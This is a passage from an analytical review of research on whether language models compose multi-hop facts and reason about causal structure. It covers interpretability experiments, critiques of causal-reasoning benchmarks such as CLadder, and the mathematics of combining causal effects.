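*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why one real fact made a difference. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also included composed facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The others appeared only in plain biographies, as did all their friends and enemies.

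Networks trained without the composed facts recalled about 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions. When the composed facts were included, the best mixture of training text raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in the exposed group, on questions that had not appeared in the final round of training. Accuracy stayed at 1% for people outside that group, although the network still recalled 82% of the single facts about them. A second network design gave almost the same result.

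The 76% probably includes a good deal of recall. Many of the added sentences gave the friend's birthday without naming the friend, so the network could store the answer as one more fact about the first person. When every added sentence named the friend, two-hop accuracy was only 2%. Three-hop accuracy stayed near 1% even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the networks learned associations with particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

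They also conclude that a network must be trained on composed facts about a person before it can combine facts about that person. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is a counterexample, since she appeared only in single facts. But her bridge was Scala, which had appeared in many contexts in the model's original training data. In the experiment on biographies, the bridge for an unexposed person was always another unexposed person. Both results would follow if success depends on how well the network has learned the bridge, but neither study varied this separately.

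Large commercial models also do better when they write out the steps. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models released up to spring 2025 on two-hop questions about real facts, counting only questions whose parts the model could answer. Without written steps, many of the models scored zero in most categories of question. The gap between the two conditions seemed to shrink in larger models, but memorised answers could also produce that trend. The researchers left out reasoning models because their chain of thought can't always be suppressed, so the results provide little evidence about how well the reasoning models of 2026 combine facts without written steps.

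### Looking for the bridge inside the network

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of six open models as they completed sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The researchers first removed sentences that a model could complete correctly from only part of the wording, for instance by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

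The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find where Lennon appears. It copies the activations from one token at one layer into a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by a placeholder. The copied activations replace the placeholder's, and the model continues the text. If it describes John Lennon, the activations contained information about him.

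In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, bridge entities like Lennon appeared at the end of phrases like "the performer of 'Imagine'" at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly. The answer appeared at the last word of the question around layer 13 or 14. Blocking information from flowing between these two positions often changed the model's output, mostly when the block was in the middle layers. We would expect this if the model looks up the performer first and then the spouse.

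When Llama 3 8B knew both facts but gave the wrong answer, the bridge appeared an average of three layers later than in successes. This supports the idea that the bridge sometimes appears too late for the network to use it. However, the delay ranged from 0.2 to 3 layers in four of the models, and in the other two the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. In Llama 3 8B, the method found the bridge in 46% of both successes and failures, but it found the answer in 74% of successes and 40% of failures. This model's problem therefore seems to lie mostly in getting from the bridge to the answer.

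Biran and colleagues then took activations from a later layer, put them back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the forward pass continue. This procedure, called back-patching, let the network use the early layers again without extra words or further training. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

That is the best evidence here for the limited-computation view, because the only change was to let the network repeat part of its computation. But a failure counted as repaired if any choice of layers produced the right answer, and a network with 32 layers offers 496 choices, so some repairs may be luck. An experiment that fixed the choice of layers in advance, and compared it with equally large but meaningless changes to the activations, would give a better estimate of how many failures the extra computation repairs.

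The order of bridge first and answer second also does not hold on longer questions. Liu and colleagues applied the same method to questions that Llama 3-8B answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at layer 5.6, which could not happen if the network found each item from the one before.

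The network may recall many related items early, including possible answers, and then select among them in later layers. In the weaker GPT-J, disturbing these early signals at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing the activations at its subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3-8B. When the models failed despite knowing every part, the later items were harder to find in the early layers, and the right answer often did not stand out from the others in the late layers. A network may thus recall a fact when asked for it directly but not in the middle of a longer question.

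Circuit tracing suggests a similar mixture. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another when it answers a two-hop question. Balesni and colleagues report that the researchers found both genuine two-hop circuits and shortcut circuits. The Othello network also seemed to have several ways of choosing a move, so a single correct answer may depend partly on both kinds of circuit.

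### Checking each fact before blaming the combination

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that combine the dates of historical events. To address the problem of unreliable knowledge, it counts a question only if the model answers correctly about every fact in several wordings and answers each sub-question correctly by itself. The model's residual composition failure is the share of these questions that it still gets wrong.

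Depending on the model, the extra check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed the sub-question test alone. Without it, the measured failure rate would have been 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, so unreliable knowledge explains only a modest part of the gap in these models.

The simplest questions ask which of two events came first, such as the invention of the telephone or the first powered flight. These questions have depth 2 in the study because they need two facts. They have no bridge, since a model can look up each date independently and compare them. In the study's main result, three models with similar factual stability differ widely at this depth. The table also includes two other tests from the study, which have more cases.

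| Model | Stable facts | Failure at depth 2 | Short questions on shared facts | Science and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88% | 0% (0 of 17) | 0% (0 of 360) | 21% (21 of 100) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 12% (3 of 25) | 11% (39 of 360) | 27% (26 of 98) |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88% | 47% (9 of 19) | 16% (59 of 360) | 24% (21 of 88) |

Yu and colleagues link the difference to training. Qwen3 learned through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, while DeepHermes learned to imitate written reasoning. But the models also differ in other ways, and the 47-point spread comes from fewer than 20 cases at each end. The spread was 16 points on the 360-question set and nearly vanished on the mixed set. Qwen3's advantage on short historical questions looks real, but its size depends heavily on the test.

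Failure rates rose quickly with the number of facts. Qwen2.5's went from 12% with two facts to 70% with four, 79% with six and 81% with eight. The failure rate also depended on the kind of question. With four facts, Qwen3 failed 93% of the time when asked to put events in order, but 38% when asked which events came after a given one. The number of facts is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because ordering four events takes more comparisons than checking each of them against one date.

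### More reasoning and more training

The standard prompt asked for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer, so the models failed even when they wrote out some reasoning. When the researchers let Qwen3 write a long chain of thought, its failure rate fell from 57% to 29% with four facts and from 92% to 23% with eight. Yu and colleagues describe the reduction as three- to fivefold, but by these figures it is twofold with four facts and fourfold with eight. Qwen2.5 improved less when they asked it to think step by step, with its failure rate falling from 70% to 39% with four facts and from 79% to 69% with six.

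A long chain of thought also helped more on some tasks than on others. With it, Qwen3 failed only 4% of the ordering questions, which had been the hardest, but still failed 53% of the questions about what came after a given event. A shortage of reasoning steps therefore explains the earlier failures on ordering questions well, but it hardly explains why Qwen3 still failed so many of the questions about what came after an event.

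The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 on questions of this kind, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer. Its knowledge of the single facts barely changed, but its residual failure fell sharply at the depths it had practised:

| Depths in training | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
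| 2, 4 and 6 (longer training) | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 (longer training) | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training on six facts greatly improved the model's performance with six but hardly helped with eight. A general procedure for comparing dates should carry over better, so the result fits the pattern-matching view. But the last row shows that the failure at eight facts was not due to the network's size.

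The gains at practised depths are somewhat doubtful because the model may have trained on the test questions and learned some of the answers. The training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly the numbers of benchmark questions at those depths, and the paper describes no separate pool of training questions. Imitation training provides some evidence against simple memorisation. Training Qwen2.5 to imitate the correct answers, with the same data at depths 2 and 4, left its failure rate at 64% with four facts, and training it to imitate written reasoning raised the rate to 77%. The gains at unpractised depths are safer evidence, but they are much smaller.

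### How far to trust the numbers

All the models in these comparisons have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. Many of the percentages are based on a few dozen cases or fewer, especially for questions with eight facts, because few questions pass both gates.

Scoring is a larger concern. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and judged that 70 of them (28%) came from scoring or formatting problems. Those cases came from the two additional tests in the first table, not from the questions used to calculate the figures by depth. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had marked the answers. One of the researchers rechecked 225 of its decisions and found that it had marked as correct only 57% of the answers the researcher accepted, and only 24% of those from Qwen2.5. The researchers deliberately included many doubtful cases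 in the sample, so these percentages exaggerate the problem, but true failure rates are probably lower than the published ones.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When asked the same 122 questions in three formats, Qwen2.5 gave the same answer in all three for only 24 of them. Removing the request for reasoning from the prompt raised the share of questions it declined to answer from 3% to 25%. Some of the responses counted as failures to combine the parts are therefore cases where the model declined to answer.

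To rule out trouble with recall, the researchers supplied invented facts in the prompt and reported that Qwen2.5 still failed 32 of 36 questions, or 88.9%. But in the May 2026 version, the rows of the results table add up to 28 failures, or 78%. They also conflict with the accuracies listed beside them. In one task the model answered 97% of 33 questions correctly, which means one error, yet the table lists 11 failures among 12 of those questions. Until the researchers correct this, the result cannot be used as evidence that models fail to combine facts when every fact is in the prompt.

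### Which view fits best

Models do fail when they know every part. The clearest evidence comes from the questions about invented families, which models still failed even though they recalled each fact perfectly and had been trained on combined questions of the same form. The cause seems to differ between two-hop questions and long comparisons of dates.

For two-hop questions answered immediately, the partial-models view fits best. The network has the facts, but in forms that work in some settings and not others, and its training data seems to affect which facts it can connect. The pattern-matching view correctly predicts this influence of training, but it does not easily explain the result for Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whom no text had linked to Martin Odersky. Limited computation probably contributes, as back-patching suggests, but it does not explain why joining facts failed completely even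 after the researchers tried to arrange them in the right order. For questions that compare many dates, much of the failure comes from writing out too few steps, particularly in ordering tasks.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on these mechanisms, notes that the field relies heavily on toy models and synthetic data, and calls for rigorous causal tests in realistic settings. One such test would train a large model on invented facts and vary separately how often the first person and the bridge appear in composed statements. If familiarity with the bridge alone were enough, the model should join facts about people who appeared in training only in single statements, which would count against a strict pattern-matching account.

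Another test would use networks that can repeat their layers or reason in hidden activations before they answer. If the failures come from too little computation, extra repetitions should let these networks combine separately learned facts without new training. If the network instead represents the entity linking two facts in incompatible forms, repetition alone should help little, and researchers would need to find a translation between the forms. If inserting that translation at a layer chosen beforehand corrected a failing network's answers to many questions, that would be much stronger evidence of incompatible forms than any accuracy score.

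## Do causal answers depend on structure or on wording?

Researchers can use two tests to find out whether a model's answers to causal questions depend on structure or on wording. A renaming test changes the names of the variables but keeps the causal structure, so the model's answer should stay the same. A structure test keeps the wording as far as possible but changes the causal structure to make the opposite answer correct. The model's answer should then flip.

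The barometer example can illustrate both tests. Suppose a question states that air pressure affects both the barometer and storms, and that a storm follows on 80% of days when the barometer has fallen and on 10% of other days. If somebody forces the barometer down, does a storm become more likely? The correct answer is no, and it stays no if X1, X2 and X3 replace "air pressure", "barometer" and "storm". But if the question states that the barometer affects storms, the answer becomes yes, even though the percentages and nearly all the words are the same.

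The table shows what three methods of answering would produce.

| Version | Correct answer | General knowledge of barometers | Comparing 80% with 10% | Using the stated structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | Yes | No |
| New names | No | A guess | Yes | No |
| New structure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither test is enough by itself. A model that only compares the percentages passes the renaming test without using the causal structure, because its answer doesn't depend on the names. If a model instead relies on general knowledge, it gets the original question right, and only changing the names or structure reveals this.

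### Two benchmarks from 2023

Much of the later work builds on two benchmarks that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. The first, Corr2Cause, asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. A question of this kind might describe a closed system of three variables in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent. Does A cause C? It does. If C caused both A and B, or if an influence ran from one of them through C to the other, A and B would correlate as well. The only structure that fits is

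A → C ← B.

Language models scored close to chance on these questions. Further training on the benchmark raised their scores, but the trained models failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the sentences. The improvement was limited to wording like that of the training examples, as the pattern-matching view predicts.

The second benchmark, CLadder, is a program that builds yes/no questions from causal graphs and calculates the correct answers. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) describes its published set of 10,112 questions, which covers all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Some questions use everyday variables such as smoking. Others swap in an unrelated variable, such as ear shape affecting tar deposits in the lungs, or use invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". With a chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 70.4% of all the questions correctly and 62.1% of the counterfactual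 ones, where guessing would score 50%.

According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), Jin and colleagues found that invented words made almost no difference to performance. They still warned that language models might be far from reasoning reliably about causes.

### Replacing the names with placeholders

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, applied a renaming test to CLadder's everyday questions. They replaced the name of each variable with a placeholder, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, and left the numbers and the rest of the sentence alone. Let q be a question and T(q) its renamed version. A reasoner R that uses only the causal model and the query must then satisfy

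R(q) = R(T(q)),

because the renaming changes neither. If a model's answer changes, the names must have influenced it.

They tested five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each rung. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Rung | Everyday names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Doing | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Imagining | 56.0% | 53.4% |

All five models did worse on the interventional questions after the renaming. So did eight of nine larger models, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters. Their average fell from 64.2% to 57.5%, and the newer models among them did no better than the older ones.

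The small models lost the most accuracy where everyday knowledge could supply the answer, which fits the claim that language models are causal parrots. Their accuracy fell by 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 points on stories about smoking, but rose by 8.8 points on stories about water. On CLadder's invented-word questions, which contain no familiar names, placeholders made no difference on average.

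Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without familiar names, but some of their comparisons are uninformative because the models were already guessing. Accuracy on the lowest rung started at 50.8%, so it had almost no room to fall. The fact that it didn't fall is therefore weak support for their argument that placeholders do more than make questions harder. On the invented-word questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" every time, Mistral-7B answered "yes" 92% of the time, and the other three models scored near chance, so the lack of a gap there is little evidence about placeholders. The interventional questions provide better evidence, because these models beat chance on them only when the names were familiar.

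The models also had to answer with a single token, so they had to read the question and do any arithmetic in one forward pass. When the researchers asked for written steps, one prompt produced no usable answer in 15% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, so some models may have run out of tokens before answering. A more structured prompt with twice that limit reduced the gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the original questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a gap of 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its responses contained no valid answer.

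The substitution also does not always preserve the question. In one printed example, "drink coffee" stays as it is but "drinking" becomes X2, so the model has to determine whether "X2 coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring. In another, "freckles" is X3 in the stated probability but X2 in the query itself, and X2 is also the name of the treatment. A careful reader could reasonably change their answer because of such errors. Yu and Zhou regard these phrases as occasional and mildly ungrammatical, and they argue that grammar cannot explain why the gap is concentrated in particular topics. But they chose their three printed examples for the largest drops in the model's confidence, and the substitution garbled all three.

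### Questions that need their nouns

Accuracy fell most on two other benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE. Both contain multiple-choice questions about everyday causes and effects, and neither includes a causal graph. When Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in both benchmarks, the average accuracy of the nine larger models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

The invariance argument does not apply here. Suppose a child dropped a vase on a stone floor, and the question is whether a pillow would have broken if dropped instead. After the substitution, an X1 dropped an X2 on an X3, and the question is whether an X4 would have broken. Even a system with perfect causal knowledge would do worse on this version, because the answer depends on what vases and pillows are.

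Yu and Zhou also found that answers changed more often when they replaced more nouns. On e-CARE, the rate at which correct answers became wrong rose from 21% for questions with at most two replaced nouns to 37% for those with eight or more. Models that relied on superficial wording would show this pattern, but so would models that needed the information in the original nouns.

### Missing information or misread information

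In a follow-up study, *Vernier*, Yu (2026) tried to determine whether placeholders remove something the model needs or leave the relevant information in its activations, but in a form that its later layers fail to use. Balesni and colleagues suspected that a similar mismatch causes two-hop failures.

In his first experiment, Yu ran Qwen2.5-7B on an original CLadder question, saved the activations at the last token about 80% of the way through the layers, and inserted them into the run on the renamed question. The model then gave the same answer as on the original in 97% of cases, and its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.5%. With activations from an unrelated question, agreement was only 68.5%.

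The copied activations clearly influence the answer, but this does not favour either explanation. The network may have mostly computed the answer by that depth, so the procedure would be copying the answer itself. Also, if the placeholders had removed information, activations from the original question would restore it.

In a second experiment, Yu trained models on 1,500 CLadder questions, each in its original and renamed form, and the gap almost disappeared on new questions. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 62.5% to 86.8% on originals and from 54.5% to 89.3% on renamed versions. Yu also fitted a probe to identify the variable names in the original questions from the model's activations, then applied it to the renamed ones. The probe's accuracy on the renamed questions rose from 48.0% before the model's training to 69.5% afterwards. If training had taught the model to ignore the story, that accuracy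 should have fallen.

However, the probe detects the story rather than the causal structure. A renamed question keeps its verbs and many other words, so a network can learn to recognise a story about a husband and an alarm from a phrase like "X2 that set the X3". The network would then be undoing the renaming rather than reasoning without names.

CRASS, which was not part of the training, provides better evidence that some information survives. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on its renamed questions rose from 49.6% to 63.9%, so at least some of the earlier errors were avoidable. On e-CARE, the gap fell only from 20.7 to 18.7 points, perhaps because more of those questions can't be answered without their original nouns.

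Two other findings weaken the case that renaming exposes a defect specific to causal reasoning. On larger samples of CLadder questions, Yu found only small gaps before training, with confidence intervals that included zero. If those samples mix all three rungs, this is roughly consistent with the earlier study, whose three gaps average 3.3 points. Yu also found a 9-point gap when Qwen2.5-7B solved non-causal logic puzzles about renamed objects. That test had only 100 questions, but it suggests that placeholders may be harder for models to keep track of even when the question isn't causal.

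### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) comes closer to testing whether answers depend on structure. It pairs similar questions that have opposite answers but involve the same three events. In one pair, the first question is whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is no, because the monsoon causes both. The second is whether the monsoon causes higher umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes.

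If every pair worked like this, the form of the question would reveal the answer, so half of the pairs have a different structure. For example, typing practice improves typing speed, and a city's budget week affects neither, so the answers to the same two forms of question are yes and no.

The researchers put one question from each pair in the training data and kept the other for the test. They used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and tested it on 1,000 questions per structure. For the results in the last column of the table, they gradually stopped scoring the model on its written steps during training, to encourage it to reason internally.

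| Structure | No training | Trained on answers only | Trained on written steps | Steps gradually left unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| Common effect | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of training on answers alone to reliance on similar wording, but the scores do not quite fit that explanation. A model that gave each test question the answer it had learned for its partner would get every question wrong, whereas this model scored a little above 50%. It doesn't seem to have copied the partner's answer or learned much about causal structure.

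Written steps helped a great deal, but they also described the structure connecting the events in each training question, and the same events appear in the test question. The model could have remembered that umbrella sales and traffic jams share a cause. It would still have had to derive a new answer from that structure, because copying the training answer would fail. So the result is some evidence that even a small model can learn to derive an answer from a structure.

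Wording still had an effect. Adding the same irrelevant passage before the steps in the training examples lowered average accuracy by 16 points for the model trained on written steps and by 9 points for the model whose training gradually stopped scoring the steps.

CausalFlip only approximates a test of structure. Each pair asks different questions about the same structure, and when the structure changes, the events change too. The questions also don't state the structure, so the model has to know, for instance, that umbrella sales do not cause traffic jams. And the scores come from models with about 3 billion parameters, which are a poor guide to how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

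### Higher scores from reasoning models

Most of the models in these studies either answered immediately or were very small. Early reasoning models reportedly score much higher on CLadder, with 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 92.2% for its o3-mini. But Vamosi points out that these figures come from only 100 questions. At that sample size, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The average also depends on how many of the harder counterfactual questions the sample happened to include.

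Vamosi therefore tested two smaller reasoning models on all 10,112 questions. Qwen3-32B got 84.2% right overall and 71.5% on counterfactual questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output got 78.0% and 67.9%. The prompt included a warning that correct answers might conflict with common sense, which may have made the models rely less on familiar names.

Letting the two models criticise each other raised their overall scores to 89.4% and 87.5%. In one exchange, the models had to decide whether talent affects how hard students admitted to elite institutions work, given that talent and hard work both affect admission and have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. One model took the correlation as evidence that it does. The other replied that looking only at admitted students creates the correlation, because a less talented student must have worked harder to get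 in. The first model then correctly changed its answer to no.

Reasoning models have also made gains on Corr2Cause, where the variables are letters and everyday knowledge is of little help.

### Comparing models with people

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measured the effect of wording more directly. They compared over 20 language models with 48 university students on 11 tasks about two independent causes of one effect:

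C₁ → E ← C₂.

In each task, the model receives the states of some variables and must give the probability of another. The models answered under eight conditions, which varied whether the variables had everyday names or random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", whether the prompt contained irrelevant sentences, and whether the model answered directly or after a chain of thought.

The tasks don't specify how strong the causes are, so no single number is correct, but the structure does imply a pattern. If nothing is known about the effect, the presence of one cause should not change the probability of the other. Once the effect is known to have occurred, the presence of one cause should make the other less likely, which psychologists call explaining away. Suppose that each cause is present half the time, that either one always produces the effect, and that nothing else does. When the effect has occurred,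 C₁ is certain to be present if C₂ is absent, but only 50% likely if C₂ is present. The difference between these probabilities, here 50 percentage points, measures explaining away.

The students' answers differed by only about 10 points. They also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other when they knew nothing about the effect. Most models explained away more strongly than the students and treated the two causes as independent.

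Dettki and colleagues summarised each model's answers with the formula

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^c₁(1 − m₂)^c₂.

Here c₁ and c₂ are 1 when the corresponding cause is present and 0 when it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that the effect occurs without either cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost as if the causes always worked and nothing else produced the effect. It did so under all eight conditions, so neither random names nor irrelevant text made much difference.

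Many other models were less stable. Irrelevant text made their answers fit the formula less well, especially when the names were random strings. It also weakened explaining away, which a chain of thought largely restored.

Gemini's consistency does not show that its probabilities were good. Real causes often fail to produce their effects, and the students may have been right to allow for factors that the story left out. All 11 tasks also used the same causal graph, so the study did not test whether answers change with causal structure. Still, a model cannot produce the right pattern for randomly named variables by recalling facts.

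### What the audit of CLadder changes

In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues published an audit of CLadder that casts doubt on many of these scores. They found that the program often produces questions that a model can answer correctly without any causal reasoning.

Many questions about whether an action will increase the chance of an outcome have this fault. A model can usually get them right by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the text contains as many as seven. Questions like the one about talent and hard work are even easier, because the answer is always no when the question asks whether one variable affects the other and always yes when it asks whether one does not affect the other. In some parts of the benchmark, knowing which story a question belongs to is often enough to predict the answer.

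To measure how well such patterns predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on features such as question length, the presence of certain phrases and a few of the percentages. It answered 87% of new questions correctly. Four open language models scored between 52% and 64% before training, above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions, and above 94% after 16,000.

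These findings change what the renaming results mean. In the study by Yu and Zhou, the small models' accuracy fell most, from 72.0% to 61.3%, on questions that can usually be answered by comparing two percentages. The drop suggests that unfamiliar names interfere with this simple comparison. It is weak evidence about reasoning about interventions, because the comparison does not distinguish forcing a variable from observing it. A lack of computation does not easily explain the drop either, since the comparison takes so few steps. The improvement in Yu's follow-up is also less impressive, because 1,500 training questions may have been enough for the models to learn the same patterns.

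Clarke and colleagues go further and argue that leading commercial models probably score high because they were exposed to CLadder. The benchmark has been public since 2023, and they cite a report that o4-mini produced CLadder-style output without being asked. They acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can check the training data.

The main experiment deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph and the background information lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing some or all of the percentages lowered it more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

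A model that does equally well without the graph might also ignore a change to it, so this is the best evidence so far on how large models would do in a structure test. But the questions were about everyday subjects, and a model can often guess the missing graph from general knowledge, such as the fact that smoking affects tar in the lungs and not the other way round. General knowledge could also explain why models beat chance without the percentages. Deleting the graph from questions with invented words would have been a stronger test.

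The audit's scores by question type are also hard to explain by learned patterns alone. In a deterministic counterfactual, the rules of the story fix exactly what would have happened.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, immediate answer | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
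| Selection, as with talent and hard work | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The selection questions contain the simplest pattern in the benchmark, and the random forest used it perfectly. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned CLadder's patterns, it should have done very well on these questions, but they were its weakest type. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than chance while both reasoning models got more than 93% right, so they were not using the same method as the random forest.

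GPT-5.5 also scored 13 points higher overall with reasoning than without it. Its training data were the same both times, and a memorised shortcut should not need a long calculation. Exposure to CLadder might still have taught the model a useful procedure, which would be hard to distinguish from causal reasoning on this benchmark.

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on CLadder's invented-word questions, almost the same as on everyday ones. This resembles passing a renaming test, but the two sets contain different questions, and the invented-word set has been public since 2023.

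The audit's most striking example of sensitivity to wording involves GPT-5.2. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question reduced its accuracy over 100 attempts from 100% to about zero. The experiment apparently used the model without reasoning. Questions of this type need some arithmetic. In Yu's example about the husband, the chance that he sets the alarm is 77%, and the alarm rings 76% of the time if he does and 26% if he doesn't. Finding the overall chance that it rings means calculating

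0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 ≈ 0.65.

GPT-5.2 answered 74.9% of such questions correctly when it responded immediately and 99.1% when it reasoned first. A model that cannot finish the calculation in one pass may rely on cues in the wording, so limited computation and pattern matching may both contribute to the same error.

Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, a separate benchmark of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. The researchers infer that the language models' success on CLadder does not generalise. They may be right, but it is strange that models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score at chance. An unusual convention in the questions or a fault in the answer key could produce the same result,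 so CounterBench needs an audit too.

### What would settle the question

Wording clearly affects the answers of models that respond immediately, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence suggests that names matter much less for reasoning models. It is still unclear whether reasoning models' answers follow the stated causal structure, because none of these studies changed the structure while keeping the events and numbers fixed.

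A better experiment would combine both tests. The barometer question can be written with either structure and with either everyday or invented names, which gives four versions, and all four can use the same percentages. A model would get credit only for answering all four correctly. Guessing would succeed once in 16 attempts, while comparing the percentages or relying on knowledge of barometers would never succeed.

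As Clarke and colleagues recommend, the researchers would have to keep the questions and the program that generates them private, and check that a simple classifier cannot predict the answers from superficial features. Each model should answer once immediately and once after writing out as much reasoning as it needs. Another set of questions should leave out the graph. With invented names, the percentages fit both structures equally well, so if a model still beat chance, the test must be flawed.

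The pattern of errors would help distinguish the three views. If a model failed when it answered immediately but got all four versions right after reasoning, the most likely cause would be too little computation. If it handled both structures with invented names but kept saying that barometers don't cause storms, it would be able to use a stated structure, but its general knowledge would be overriding that structure. If it handled both structures only with everyday names, its grasp of causal structure would depend on familiar content, which both the pattern-matching and the partial-models views allow. Researchers could then choose between those two views by testing everyday events that rarely appear together in training text. A pattern matcher should fail on these, but a model with a usable representation of each event might not.

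## Do models combine causal effects correctly?

A causal question can have parts, like a two-hop question. If Xinyu's mood affects Celine's, and Celine's affects Daphne's, then Xinyu's effect on Daphne follows from the two separate effects. Maasch and colleagues call working this out compositional causal reasoning, which also includes finding a missing effect from the total and the other effects. They built a test that can reveal contradictions between a model's answers about the separate effects and its answer about the total effect.

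### Two measures of a causal effect

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference that an intervention makes to the average outcome:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].

E stands for the average, and X and Y each equal 1 if their event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the barometer example, the chance of a storm is 24% whether somebody forces the mercury down or holds it up, so the ATE is 0. In the rival graph, where the barometer causes the storm, the chances are 80% and 10% respectively, so the ATE is 0.70.

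An average can hide opposite effects. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 50 would recover only if they took a drug and 20 would recover only if they didn't. The ATE is 0.3, because the harm cancels part of the benefit. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) counts only the first group, so it is 0.5. It is the chance that the outcome would happen with the cause and would not happen without it:

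PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0),

where Y₁ is the value Y would take if someone set X to 1, and Y₀ is its value if someone set X to 0. Nobody can both take a drug and not take it, so the PNS belongs on the top rung of Pearl's ladder, with the other counterfactuals. If the cause never prevents the outcome, there is no harm to subtract and the PNS equals the ATE. This condition is monotonicity.

### When effects multiply

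Maasch and colleagues adapted a word problem about a party from *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024). A simplified version has four guests. Celine is happy if Xinyu is happy or if she gets at least seven candies herself. Daphne depends on Celine in the same way, and Yasmin on Daphne:

Xinyu → Celine → Daphne → Yasmin

Suppose that Celine gets enough candies 20% of the time, Daphne 50% and Yasmin 10%, all independently. Xinyu's mood then decides Celine's in the other 80% of cases, so the first link has a PNS of 0.8. The other two have 0.5 and 0.9. Xinyu's mood decides Yasmin's only if none of the three gets enough candies, which has a probability of

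0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The theorem of Maasch and colleagues extends this rule to graphs with many routes from cause to effect. It relies on cutpoints, which are variables that every route must pass through. The cutpoints divide the graph into blocks. If Rᵢ and Lᵢ are the first and last variables of block i, then

PNS(X, Y) = PNS(R₁, L₁) × PNS(R₂, L₂) × …

The theorem assumes that the graph has one starting variable, one final variable, at least one cutpoint and no hidden common causes. These assumptions exclude the original barometer graph, in which one cause has two separate effects, and graphs in which two independent causes share an effect.

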